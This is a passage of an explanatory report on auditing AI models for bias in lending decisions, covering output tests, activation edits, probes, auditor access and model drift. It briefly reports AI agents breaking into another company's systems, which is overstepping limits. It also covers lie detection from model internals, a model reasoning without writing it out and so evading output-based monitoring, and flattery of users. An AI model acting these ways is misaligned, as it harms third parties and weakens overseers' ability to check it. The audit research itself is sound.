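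The choice of task also affects the results of tests for accent bias. *VIBE* (2026) tested models that process recorded speech. On one collection of recordings by people with different first languages, the average difference between accents was 8.25 on the study's scale when the models gave advice, but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared answers to speakers with different accents. Answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of helpfulness comparisons, the lowest rate of any accent, but 88% of respectfulness comparisons were ties. A bank that checked its telephone assistant only for rudeness could therefore miss that some customers were getting worse advice.

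### Whether benchmark scores predict decisions

Providers commonly test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a standard scoring method. The bias and integrity part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists three evaluations: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. BBQ asks questions about short scenarios involving social groups. Some scenarios contain the answer, while others give too little information, to test whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. These results help compare models, but a bank also needs to know whether they predict the model's decisions about its applicants.

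*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the social status a model associates with a surname predicts how that surname affects its decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some strongly linked to the country's elite. Eight recent models first divided 100 points among levels of social status for each surname. They then scored candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same evidence presented under different surnames.

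Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points for high status than common surnames, but it scored candidates with either kind of surname practically the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association between surname and status and its effect on decisions was 0.20. That figure is very uncertain with so few models, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 0.8. In a finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.065, which is almost no relationship.

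A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large if the sample was too small to detect it. Abdullah X therefore also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a limit set in advance, here 0.10 standard deviations. Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano failed because their results were too imprecise, even though neither showed a significant preference for elite surnames. An auditor who wants to report that a model has no important gap should use an equivalence test.

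Earlier studies disagree on whether bias in a model's associations predicts bias in its behavior. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its applications. But Bai and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with stronger stereotypes on a word-association test also tended to make more biased decisions. The results may differ because Bai's models compared two candidates, whereas Abdullah X's profiles gave evidence on four relevant criteria. A stereotype may have more influence when a prompt gives little else to base a choice on.

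Some tests measure behavior even less directly related to a model's decisions. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. They told models which category to assign to each name, such as "career" for men's names and "family" for women's, and counted the tokens the models used to reason. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction contradicted a common association.

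That is evidence of stereotyped processing but not of unequal treatment, because the instruction had already determined the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often showed the opposite pattern, and "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, but Lee and Lai found that these mentions did not explain the pattern. The mentions still show that a model can recognise a famous test, so it may behave differently on that test than on a loan application. The result can also depend on the model's settings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching reasoning on reduced bias in some model families on a similar word-association test.

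### Testing the bank's own use

A test designed for a single use avoids many of these problems. The bank knows its prompt, its languages and the kinds of people who apply, so the test does not have to cover everything a general-purpose model can do. The bank's auditor could take 1,500 past applications, create two versions of each with names from a pool of several hundred, and run both versions through the model with the settings the bank will use. If the model only writes summaries, the auditor would also need loan officers to make decisions from those summaries. Each officer should see only one version of an application, because seeing both would reveal the purpose of the test.

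Even a well-designed correspondence experiment measures only differences in treatment, so it would not have detected the loan classifier's 12-point gap in outcomes. The auditor should also run the model on a representative set of real applications with their details unchanged, and compare approval rates between groups.

A provider cannot do this work for every customer, because it does not know their prompts or applicants. It could help by publishing its results for each task instead of a single average, so the bank could see which groups and decisions to test first. The bank would have to repeat its test whenever it rewrote the prompt. In the hiring experiments, adding a description of the company to the prompt was enough to create a gap of several points.

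## Inspecting the model's internals

An output test can show that a name changes a model's decision, but not how. No single parameter in a foundation model stands for nationality or income, so an auditor with access to the model's internals usually studies its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. Each token of a loan application has its own list of activations at each layer, often thousands of numbers long. The auditor can look in these lists for a difference between groups of applicants, alter it, and see whether the decisions change.

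### Editing a demographic direction

Karvonen and Marks, whose realistic hiring prompts produced gaps that simpler prompts had not, also tried to remove those gaps from inside the model. Their method treats a list of activations as a point in space, with one dimension for each number. If a model represents race consistently, the points for texts about Black people and white people should differ in a consistent direction. The procedure has five steps:

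1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each entry by that activation's standard deviation, so that entries which vary a lot anyway do not dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the demographic direction, u.
3. Calculate how far along u each group's average lies. The midpoint between the two positions, b, serves as the neutral value.
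4. While the model processes a new input, move its activations along u until their position is b.
5. Measure the model's decisions again.

If v is the original list of activations, the edited list is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

The position of v along u, written v·u, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together at every token in every layer.

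In an invented model, one layer has only two activations. They average (8, 5) for group A and (2, 1) for group B, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing the difference, (6, 4), by the standard deviations gives (3, 4), and scaling that to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Group A's average lies at 8 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 8.8 along this direction and group B's at 2.0, so the midpoint is 5.4. The auditor submits one loan application under two names. The later layers approve the loan if the two activations add up to more than 7.

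| | Name from group A | Name from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (7, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Position along u | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Sum and decision | 13, approve | 3, refuse |
| Movement along u to reach 5.4 | −3.6 | +3.2 |
| Edited activations | (4.84, 3.12) | (2.92, 4.56) |
| New sum and decision | 7.96, approve | 7.48, approve |

The edit removes the difference in decisions but only part of the difference in activations. Both versions now lie at 5.4 along u, but they still differ perpendicular to u. With a cut-off of 7.7, the model would again approve one and refuse the other. In this example, this remaining difference comes from dividing by the standard deviations, which tilted u away from the line between the two averages.

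Karvonen and Marks found their directions with short scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study, then applied the directions to real résumés. They could edit only the four open models, because the method requires access to a model's activations. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 percentage point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. The edit also reduced the gaps that appeared when a college was the only clue to a candidate's race, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways.

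Moving the position along u to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. Where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. A cruder edit, which deleted the position along u, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

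### What the edit establishes

Since the researchers changed only the activations, the fall in the gaps is good evidence that the demographic directions contribute to the decisions. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the fall, because the models' exam scores and acceptance rates hardly changed. An auditor could check this by moving the activations just as far along a random direction, which should leave the gaps roughly unchanged.

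The edit does not show whether the direction's influence came from web pages in pretraining, people's ratings in post-training, or both. Comparing the model's internals before and after post-training can narrow this down. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Post-training had moved the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and those of race and gender towards higher odds. Earlier causal tracing in small open models pointed to pretraining as the main source of stereotypes, so the source may depend on the model and the kind of bias.

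The same study also traces the contrast to the unequal representation of marginalised groups in the training data. This claim is harder to establish because race, gender and disability differ in many ways besides how often people write about them, and three attributes are too few to show which difference is responsible.

A successful edit also does not show that group membership has no other way of influencing the model's decisions. The remaining gap of up to 2.5 points could be chance, or it could come from information that the direction does not capture. Even a gap of zero would apply only to the prompts tested. Karvonen and Marks looked at two races and two genders, and they aimed to neutralise the influence of these attributes on decisions without erasing every association. An edited model could therefore make fair hiring decisions and still write stories in which every nurse is female.

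### Internal differences behind equal decisions

A model's internal representations can also differ between demographic groups when its decisions do not. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction in the models' activations that represents expertise. Pushing the activations along this direction changed hiring rates in every model tested, which suggests the models use it to judge candidates. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the models' representations distinguished the groups. The study concludes that behavioural tests often underestimate such distinctions.

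Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard. A model has to represent gender to write "she" in the right places, and an applicant who gets the same decision as everyone else has not been treated unequally. But the hiring experiments showed that a longer prompt can create a gap that a short one did not, and an internal difference in judged expertise is an obvious place for such a gap to start. An auditor who finds such a difference should try harder prompts before reporting that the model is fair.

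*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a way to test whether a hidden difference between two groups could affect credit decisions. The auditor takes the average difference between the groups' activations, adds it to or subtracts it from the activations for one application at a time, and counts how many decisions flip. If the model treats the groups symmetrically, shifts in either direction should flip about the same number of decisions. If shifting towards group B turned 30% of group A's approvals into refusals, but shifting towards group A turned only 5% of group B's approvals into refusals, the auditor would have found a bias that equal approval rates had hidden.

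The study multiplies the difference between the groups by factors from 5 to 40 when it shifts the model's activations. Unless the researchers rescaled the difference first, even the smallest shift is five times the average distance between the groups, much larger than the shift a change of name would normally cause. Decisions that flip under shifts this large show that the model can respond to the difference, but they are weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

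A simpler method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict something such as the applicant's gender from the model's activations. A probe that fails can be informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations.

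A successful probe does not prove that a network has learned anything. "Maria" and "Mark" enter the network as different numbers and usually come out different, so a probe could tell them apart even without any learning. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions because the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. An auditor who searches dozens of layers and hundreds of token positions for a trace of race risks a similar false positive, and should repeat the search on a copy of the model with random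 parameters.

Newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions can reveal traits a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. For the bank, they might show that a model inferred an applicant's gender from a file that never stated it. However, training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. A model may also infer a trait without using it in the decision, so the auditor would still have to edit the model's representation of the trait and measure the decisions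 again.

### Attempts at a full explanation

None of these methods explains a decision as completely as six weights explain the loan classifier's. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought a complete explanation by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has moved towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Work on tools that turn activations into text has progressed further, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

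Lindsey also gives a reason to want access to internals in the meantime. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a weaker check. It was already a weak check for bias, since the models' explanations in the hiring experiments never mentioned the candidate's race or gender.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic about full explanation. He argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, after finding cases such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this mixing to ordinary, mostly fixable problems, and he calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he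 is right, a bank's auditor would need to know how thousands of understandable neurons combined to produce one loan refusal.

### Levels of access

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the provider. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Correspondence experiments |
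| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Seeing "yes" fall from 90% to 60% when the answer stays the same |
| White-box | Parameters, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune | Finding and editing a demographic direction |
| De facto white-box | The same tests, run indirectly, with no way to copy the parameters | The same edit, run on the provider's computers |
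| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests | Searching the corpus, or choosing tests that the provider did not run |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. Queries also test the whole product, including any filters on the model's answers. If a provider filters out insults, an auditor who sees only the filtered text cannot tell whether the model still ranks the insulted group lower.

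In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to also inspecting every component. Their main argument is that query results are evidence about the particular model people will use, whereas the same training data or code can produce many different models. Black-box tests also cost less, need less expertise and still work when the provider changes the architecture, so auditors can apply one standard test to many systems. Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access, so the disagreement is mostly about what auditors should get by default.

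Providers have several reasons to limit auditors' access. The parameters and training methods are trade secrets, and anyone who obtained the parameters could run the model without paying for it or remove its safeguards. Training data can contain personal information. Some laws allow for these concerns. California's privacy act, for example, requires certain businesses to submit risk assessments but does not require them to divulge trade secrets in them. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also limit access because a thorough audit might expose flaws that damage their reputation or make them legally liable.

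A provider could give auditors partial access in several ways. It could offer a research interface through which auditors run their own analyses while the parameters stay on its servers. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the parameters. Alternatively, the auditor could develop a test on a mock model and send it to the provider to run on the real one. Karvonen and Marks's method would suit this arrangement, since the auditor needs only the decisions before and after the edit. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the provider's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, bound by confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors.

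An invitation to the provider's offices does not guarantee much access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

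### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access is worth compared with more queries or more computing power. Their fairness experiment asked an automated auditor to estimate the demographic parity gap of a classifier it had never seen. They trained 1,650 classifiers on synthetic data, deliberately giving them a wide range of gaps. The auditor was itself a neural network, which learned from 1,155 of these classifiers, and the researchers tested it on 253 others. They varied three things:

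- access, from the classifier's decisions alone to all of its hidden layers
- data, from 4 to 100 queries per estimate
- computing power, from 500 to 200,000 parameters in the auditor's network.

Deeper access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, where 0.01 is one percentage point of the gap. A larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the network had at least 10,000 parameters. Access helped most when the auditor had many queries but little computing power.

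Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. The main limit is the number of cases. With 100 queries split evenly between two groups and approval rates near 50%, a gap estimated by counting approvals would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and access to the internals would not remove the need for a larger sample.

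The experiment differs greatly from an audit of a foundation model. Each classifier had fewer than 900 parameters and five inputs, one of which was group membership. A language model has to infer the group from a name, a college or a dialect, and its internals might reveal inferences that a few queries would miss. An auditor of one commercial model also has no collection of similar models with known gaps to learn from. The experiment measured how well an auditor can estimate a gap, not how well they can find its cause.

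How much access helped depended on the task. Access was decisive for detecting manipulated evidence, because an auditor who saw only the classifier's decisions did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made.

A third experiment, using four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, tested how well an auditor could tell lies from honest replies. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen lie looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. A provider could therefore give an auditor much of the benefit of internal access while revealing only a small part of the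 model.

The detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were missing from their training, and for some of these lies deeper access made the results worse. A probe for bias might fail in the same way if, for instance, it learned from names and then missed bias related to dialect. The directions of Karvonen and Marks did carry over from one kind of signal to another, but an auditor would have to check that for each new signal.

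Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together, according to the audit's purpose. If a provider refuses to reveal activations, the bank's auditor could ask for a large allowance of free queries instead. These would probably be more useful than activations for measuring a gap in approvals, but a poor substitute if the bank wanted to know what inside the model produced the gap.

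## How the audited model comes to differ from the one in use

Output tests and edits to a model's activations provide evidence about the model as it was during the audit. A bank's applicants may encounter a different system, because the bank adds its own instructions, documents and filters, and the provider can alter or replace the model after the audit.

### What a deployer adds

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A deployer can also fine-tune the model, filter its answers, give it tools such as a credit calculator, or have it search documents before it answers (*retrieval-augmented generation*). The provider may have added its own system prompt, which the deployer usually cannot read.

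*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested how system prompts affect six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers told each model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to a Christian") or in the user's message ("I am a Christian"). The model then described 50 demographic groups to each audience, and the researchers measured the spread between the most and least negative descriptions of each group. In five of the six models, the spread was larger when the information came from the system prompt. GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference.

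When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user disclosed this in their own message instead, the model described centrists neutrally. The models' rankings of people for scarce resources, such as organ transplants, also differed depending on whether the information was in the system prompt or the user's message. The experiment does not isolate the effect of position, because only the system prompt included an instruction to answer in keeping with the user's identity. It does show that two sentences from a deployer can change how a model portrays people.

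Fine-tuning can reduce bias or bring it back. When *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added demographic and socioeconomic details to patient descriptions, a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned for triage kept its original answer in about 96% of cases and was among the most stable models tested. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) found that whatever kind of fairness the original developer had trained into a model, some later fine-tuning could undo it, although the developer's choice still imposed trade-offs on the deployer.

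Retrieval adds another possible source of bias. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that stereotyped language in the document store can influence the model's answers. If a bank's model retrieves old refusal letters, its answers could reflect the prejudices of the loan officers who wrote them. In experiments for *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), the effect of retrieval on fairness depended heavily on the model's size, and small models had enough trouble with fairness that the researchers built a filter to remove biased documents.

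A deployer may also add an instruction that fails to reduce bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on job applications in a Japanese setting and found that they favoured women. Telling the models to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, whereas removing the candidate's name almost eliminated it. The name was the main clue to gender in that test, but in other applications a college or writing style could still reveal a person's group.

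An audit of the bare model still helps the auditor decide what to test. *Bias after Prompting* (Apple, 2025) compared models' biases before and after adapting them with prompts. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in a test of pronouns, and in question answering it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. But a correlation does not show how large the biases are, so the auditor also has to measure them in the finished product.

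### Auditing in layers

Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the provider, the model and the products that people build with it.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the provider develops models, manages risks, keeps records and assigns responsibility | Staff, facilities and documents |
| Model | Abilities and limitations before anyone adapts the model, and the training data | Parameters and training data |
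| Application | Whether a product is legal, suits the model's intended use and treats people acceptably, before and after release | Usually inputs and outputs only |

Each audit would inform the others. If a model auditor found that the model misreads some dialects, the auditor of the bank's product would check whether the bank had allowed for this. The provider would use logs from the bank to help revise the model, and the governance auditor would check that the provider had a procedure for doing so.

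Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors can best judge discrimination at the application level, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the jurisdiction. Yet they would require only governance and model audits of all providers, and would use application audits selectively. This is a practical compromise, since a few companies train these models and a great many build on them. But some products would go without the audit best suited to finding discrimination, so regulators would have to choose carefully which ones to include, with lending an obvious candidate. The proposal also does not settle who should carry out the audits.

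Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that auditors can miss problems even if they examine both the model and the finished application. They use *cascade* to mean components acting on each other's outputs. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this problem. Testing the whole chatbot might, but would not show which component to fix. The companies that supply the components may not know either, because each usually sees only its own part.

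A bank could look for such effects by switching components on and off. Suppose it measures the approval gap between two groups in four versions of its loan assistant:

| | No retrieved documents | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| No bank instructions | 1 point | 2 points |
| Bank instructions | 2 points | 8 points |

Each addition alone raises the gap by 1 point, so an auditor who tested them separately would expect a gap of 3 points with both. The actual gap is 8 points, and the extra 5 come from the combination. This could happen if the instructions tell the model to follow precedent and the documents contain biased precedents. Ten optional components would give 1,024 versions to test, so the bank would have to concentrate on the combinations it uses. Neumann and Singh give an argument and illustrations but no measurements, so it is unclear how often combinations produce effects this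 large.

### Drift behind a name

The bank knows when it changes its own instructions, but it may not know when the provider changes the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. *Version drift* occurs when the provider changes how it serves an unchanged model, for example by adding a safety filter or changing the default settings. *Product drift* occurs when the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that a name referred to.

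*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a served model can undergo, including further fine-tuning and *quantization*, which stores the parameters less precisely to save computing power. Customers see only that the answers are different, so it can be hard for them to tell what changed. Some changes are accidents or sabotage. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. Two of these were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

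### The same audit a year later

To see how long an audit result lasts, Facchini ran the same test on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18 and 19 October 2026. Facchini prompted models to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how many euros. Every prompt used the same pitch for a language-learning tool and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university.

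The study used 36 names, three for each gender in six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. It also used three pairs of universities, each with one elite member: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Combining each name with each university gave 216 profiles. Each run presented every profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls, and the whole study made 248,400 calls over 13 months.

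Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service the audit used. GPT-4.1 had a dated name, which providers offer to customers who want a fixed version.

The study reports each bias as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

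| Effect in GPT-4.1 | d, Sept 2025 | d, Sept 2026 | d, Oct 2026 | p-value for the change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.084 |
| French name (against White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| Chinese university (against US) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.039 |
| British university (against US) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.102 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.480 |

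The premium for French names had disappeared, and the premium for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. An exploratory analysis traced the smaller university premium to one pair of universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while the gaps for the British and Chinese pairs hardly changed.

If every call counts as independent evidence, the changes in the first four rows are all statistically significant. But the calls reuse 36 names, and the French premium comes from comparing only six French names with six White American ones. Facchini therefore also ran the tests at the level of names, and the table shows those p-values. A p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if nothing had really changed.

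The study tested nine effects, the five in the table and four for the other groups of names. Because testing many effects makes false positives more likely, it used the Holm correction, a slightly less strict version of the Bonferroni correction. This method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.0056, and goes on to the next only if the smallest is below that threshold. The smallest was 0.015, so none of the nine effects is statistically significant after correction.

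The study's main evidence is a *joint test*, which gives the probability of nine changes of this size, taken together, if none of the effects had really changed. That probability was 0.005, or one in 200. Several fairly unusual changes can together be strong evidence even if none is convincing alone. The auditor can say that the model's pattern of bias changed, but not which bias changed. Even that conclusion may be slightly overstated, because joint tests tend to find too many differences when there are few names. Facchini reports a method that guards against this only for the individual effects.

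### Successors and short-term changes

A bank whose model is no longer available will probably move to the provider's next one. Facchini compared each of the four original models with its successor, and the overall pattern of the nine effects differed significantly in all four pairs. The table shows the premium for elite universities.

| Provider | Original | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 (d = 0.37) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
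| Google | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

Mistral's premium fell in euros while d more than doubled, because the standard deviation of its amounts dropped from €106,000 to €39,000. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could mislead the client about whether the bias had grown. Only DeepSeek's premium changed significantly after correction for all 36 comparisons. The study tested only OpenAI's pair of models on the same day. For the other pairs, the effect of the new model can't be separated from other things that may have changed over the year.

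DeepSeek's premium also changed form. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the newer one funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An audit of only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

The October run shows how much results can change in five weeks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's successor and Mistral's successor showed no change that remained significant after correction. For Claude Fable 5.1, which had no predecessor in the study, the elite premium rose from d = 0.71 to 0.88, a significant change even at the level of names. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change was not significant at that level. Its premium had already varied between 0.27 and 0.42 within the September run, so the model may be unstable.

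GPT-4.1's elite premium was steady between September and October 2026, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for its earlier fall. But one repetition gives a poor estimate of ordinary variation, and Claude changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in twelve months. Repeating the test several times around each date would help separate lasting changes from temporary ones.

### How much notice customers get

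Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documents and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The notice these companies promise before retiring a generally available model ranges from none to six months.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
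| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. The study covers only public documents, so it would miss any better terms that larger customers may have negotiated. One person coded the passages with help from a language model, and no second reader coded them for comparison.

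A model's name can also stay in use after the provider replaces the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Changes in how a provider serves the same model are even harder to date. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year but does not say when. Anthropic did give a date for one such change, saying it redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same parameters and a new safety filter.

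### Lasting bias and expiring evidence

Facchini explains these findings with a theory of *evidence anchoring*. How long an audit result stays valid depends on whether the bias is specific to one model or shared by a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. Models trained on similar data may share a bias that persists from one to the next. But an audit measures one model on one date, and its result is no longer valid once the provider changes that model. The deploying organisation does not control these changes but is still accountable for the system, and its audit evidence may be about a version it no longer uses.

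The elite premium fits this account well. It was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch. In October, six models judged five more pitches, for products such as bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app. The premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, Facchini chose elite education partly because the premium was large and present in every model, so its persistence is weak evidence for a general rule about bias. GPT-4.1's premium for French names disappeared within a year, though the model's name did not change. Elite education is also not a protected characteristic, and Facchini does not claim that rewarding it is unfair. Someone would have to repeat the test with race or disability to learn whether those biases also last. The study covers a single task, and Facchini wrote the theory and most of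 the hypotheses after seeing the results from the first two dates. Only the prediction that the premium would hold across pitches came before the data.

The cause of GPT-4.1's change is also unknown. The 2025 and 2026 prompts are identical, character for character, so a change in wording can't explain it. But the 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them, so OpenAI could have replaced GPT-4.1 or changed how it served the model.

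Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues offers some independent evidence. They tracked 189 *endpoints*, the addresses to which customers send requests, for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This does not rule out a change to GPT-4.1, because their method flagged only large shifts and most of Facchini's year came after the monitoring ended. When the team asked companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

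Open models also change in behaviour between releases. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions from each. Scores changed by an average of 8.00 percentage points between generations, compared with about 2.22 expected from chance alone. The newer model scored lower in 47.5% of cases, so a customer cannot assume that an upgrade is an improvement.

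Scores on the two bias benchmarks moved by different amounts between model generations, by an average of 14.6 points on BBQ and 4.5 on a version of CrowS-Pairs. Gemma's BBQ score rose from 30.3% to 65.0% between its second and third generations. The BBQ score here is the share of correct answers, so some of that increase may reflect better reading comprehension rather than less stereotyping.

Fan and colleagues used modified versions of four of the five benchmarks and tested models with at most 12 billion parameters, so the changes may differ in size for commercial models. The comparison is also not direct evidence of version drift, because each generation was released as a new model. It supports the narrower conclusion that a score for one model in a family is a poor substitute for testing the next.

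### Keeping an audit up to date

One remedy Facchini proposes is to audit a class of models instead of a single one. An auditor might test a provider's last three models for the same bias. If all three favoured the same group, the auditor would have good reason to expect the bias in the fourth, but would not know its size, which the four-fifths ratio and similar standards depend on. So the bank would still have to test the fourth model on its own applications.

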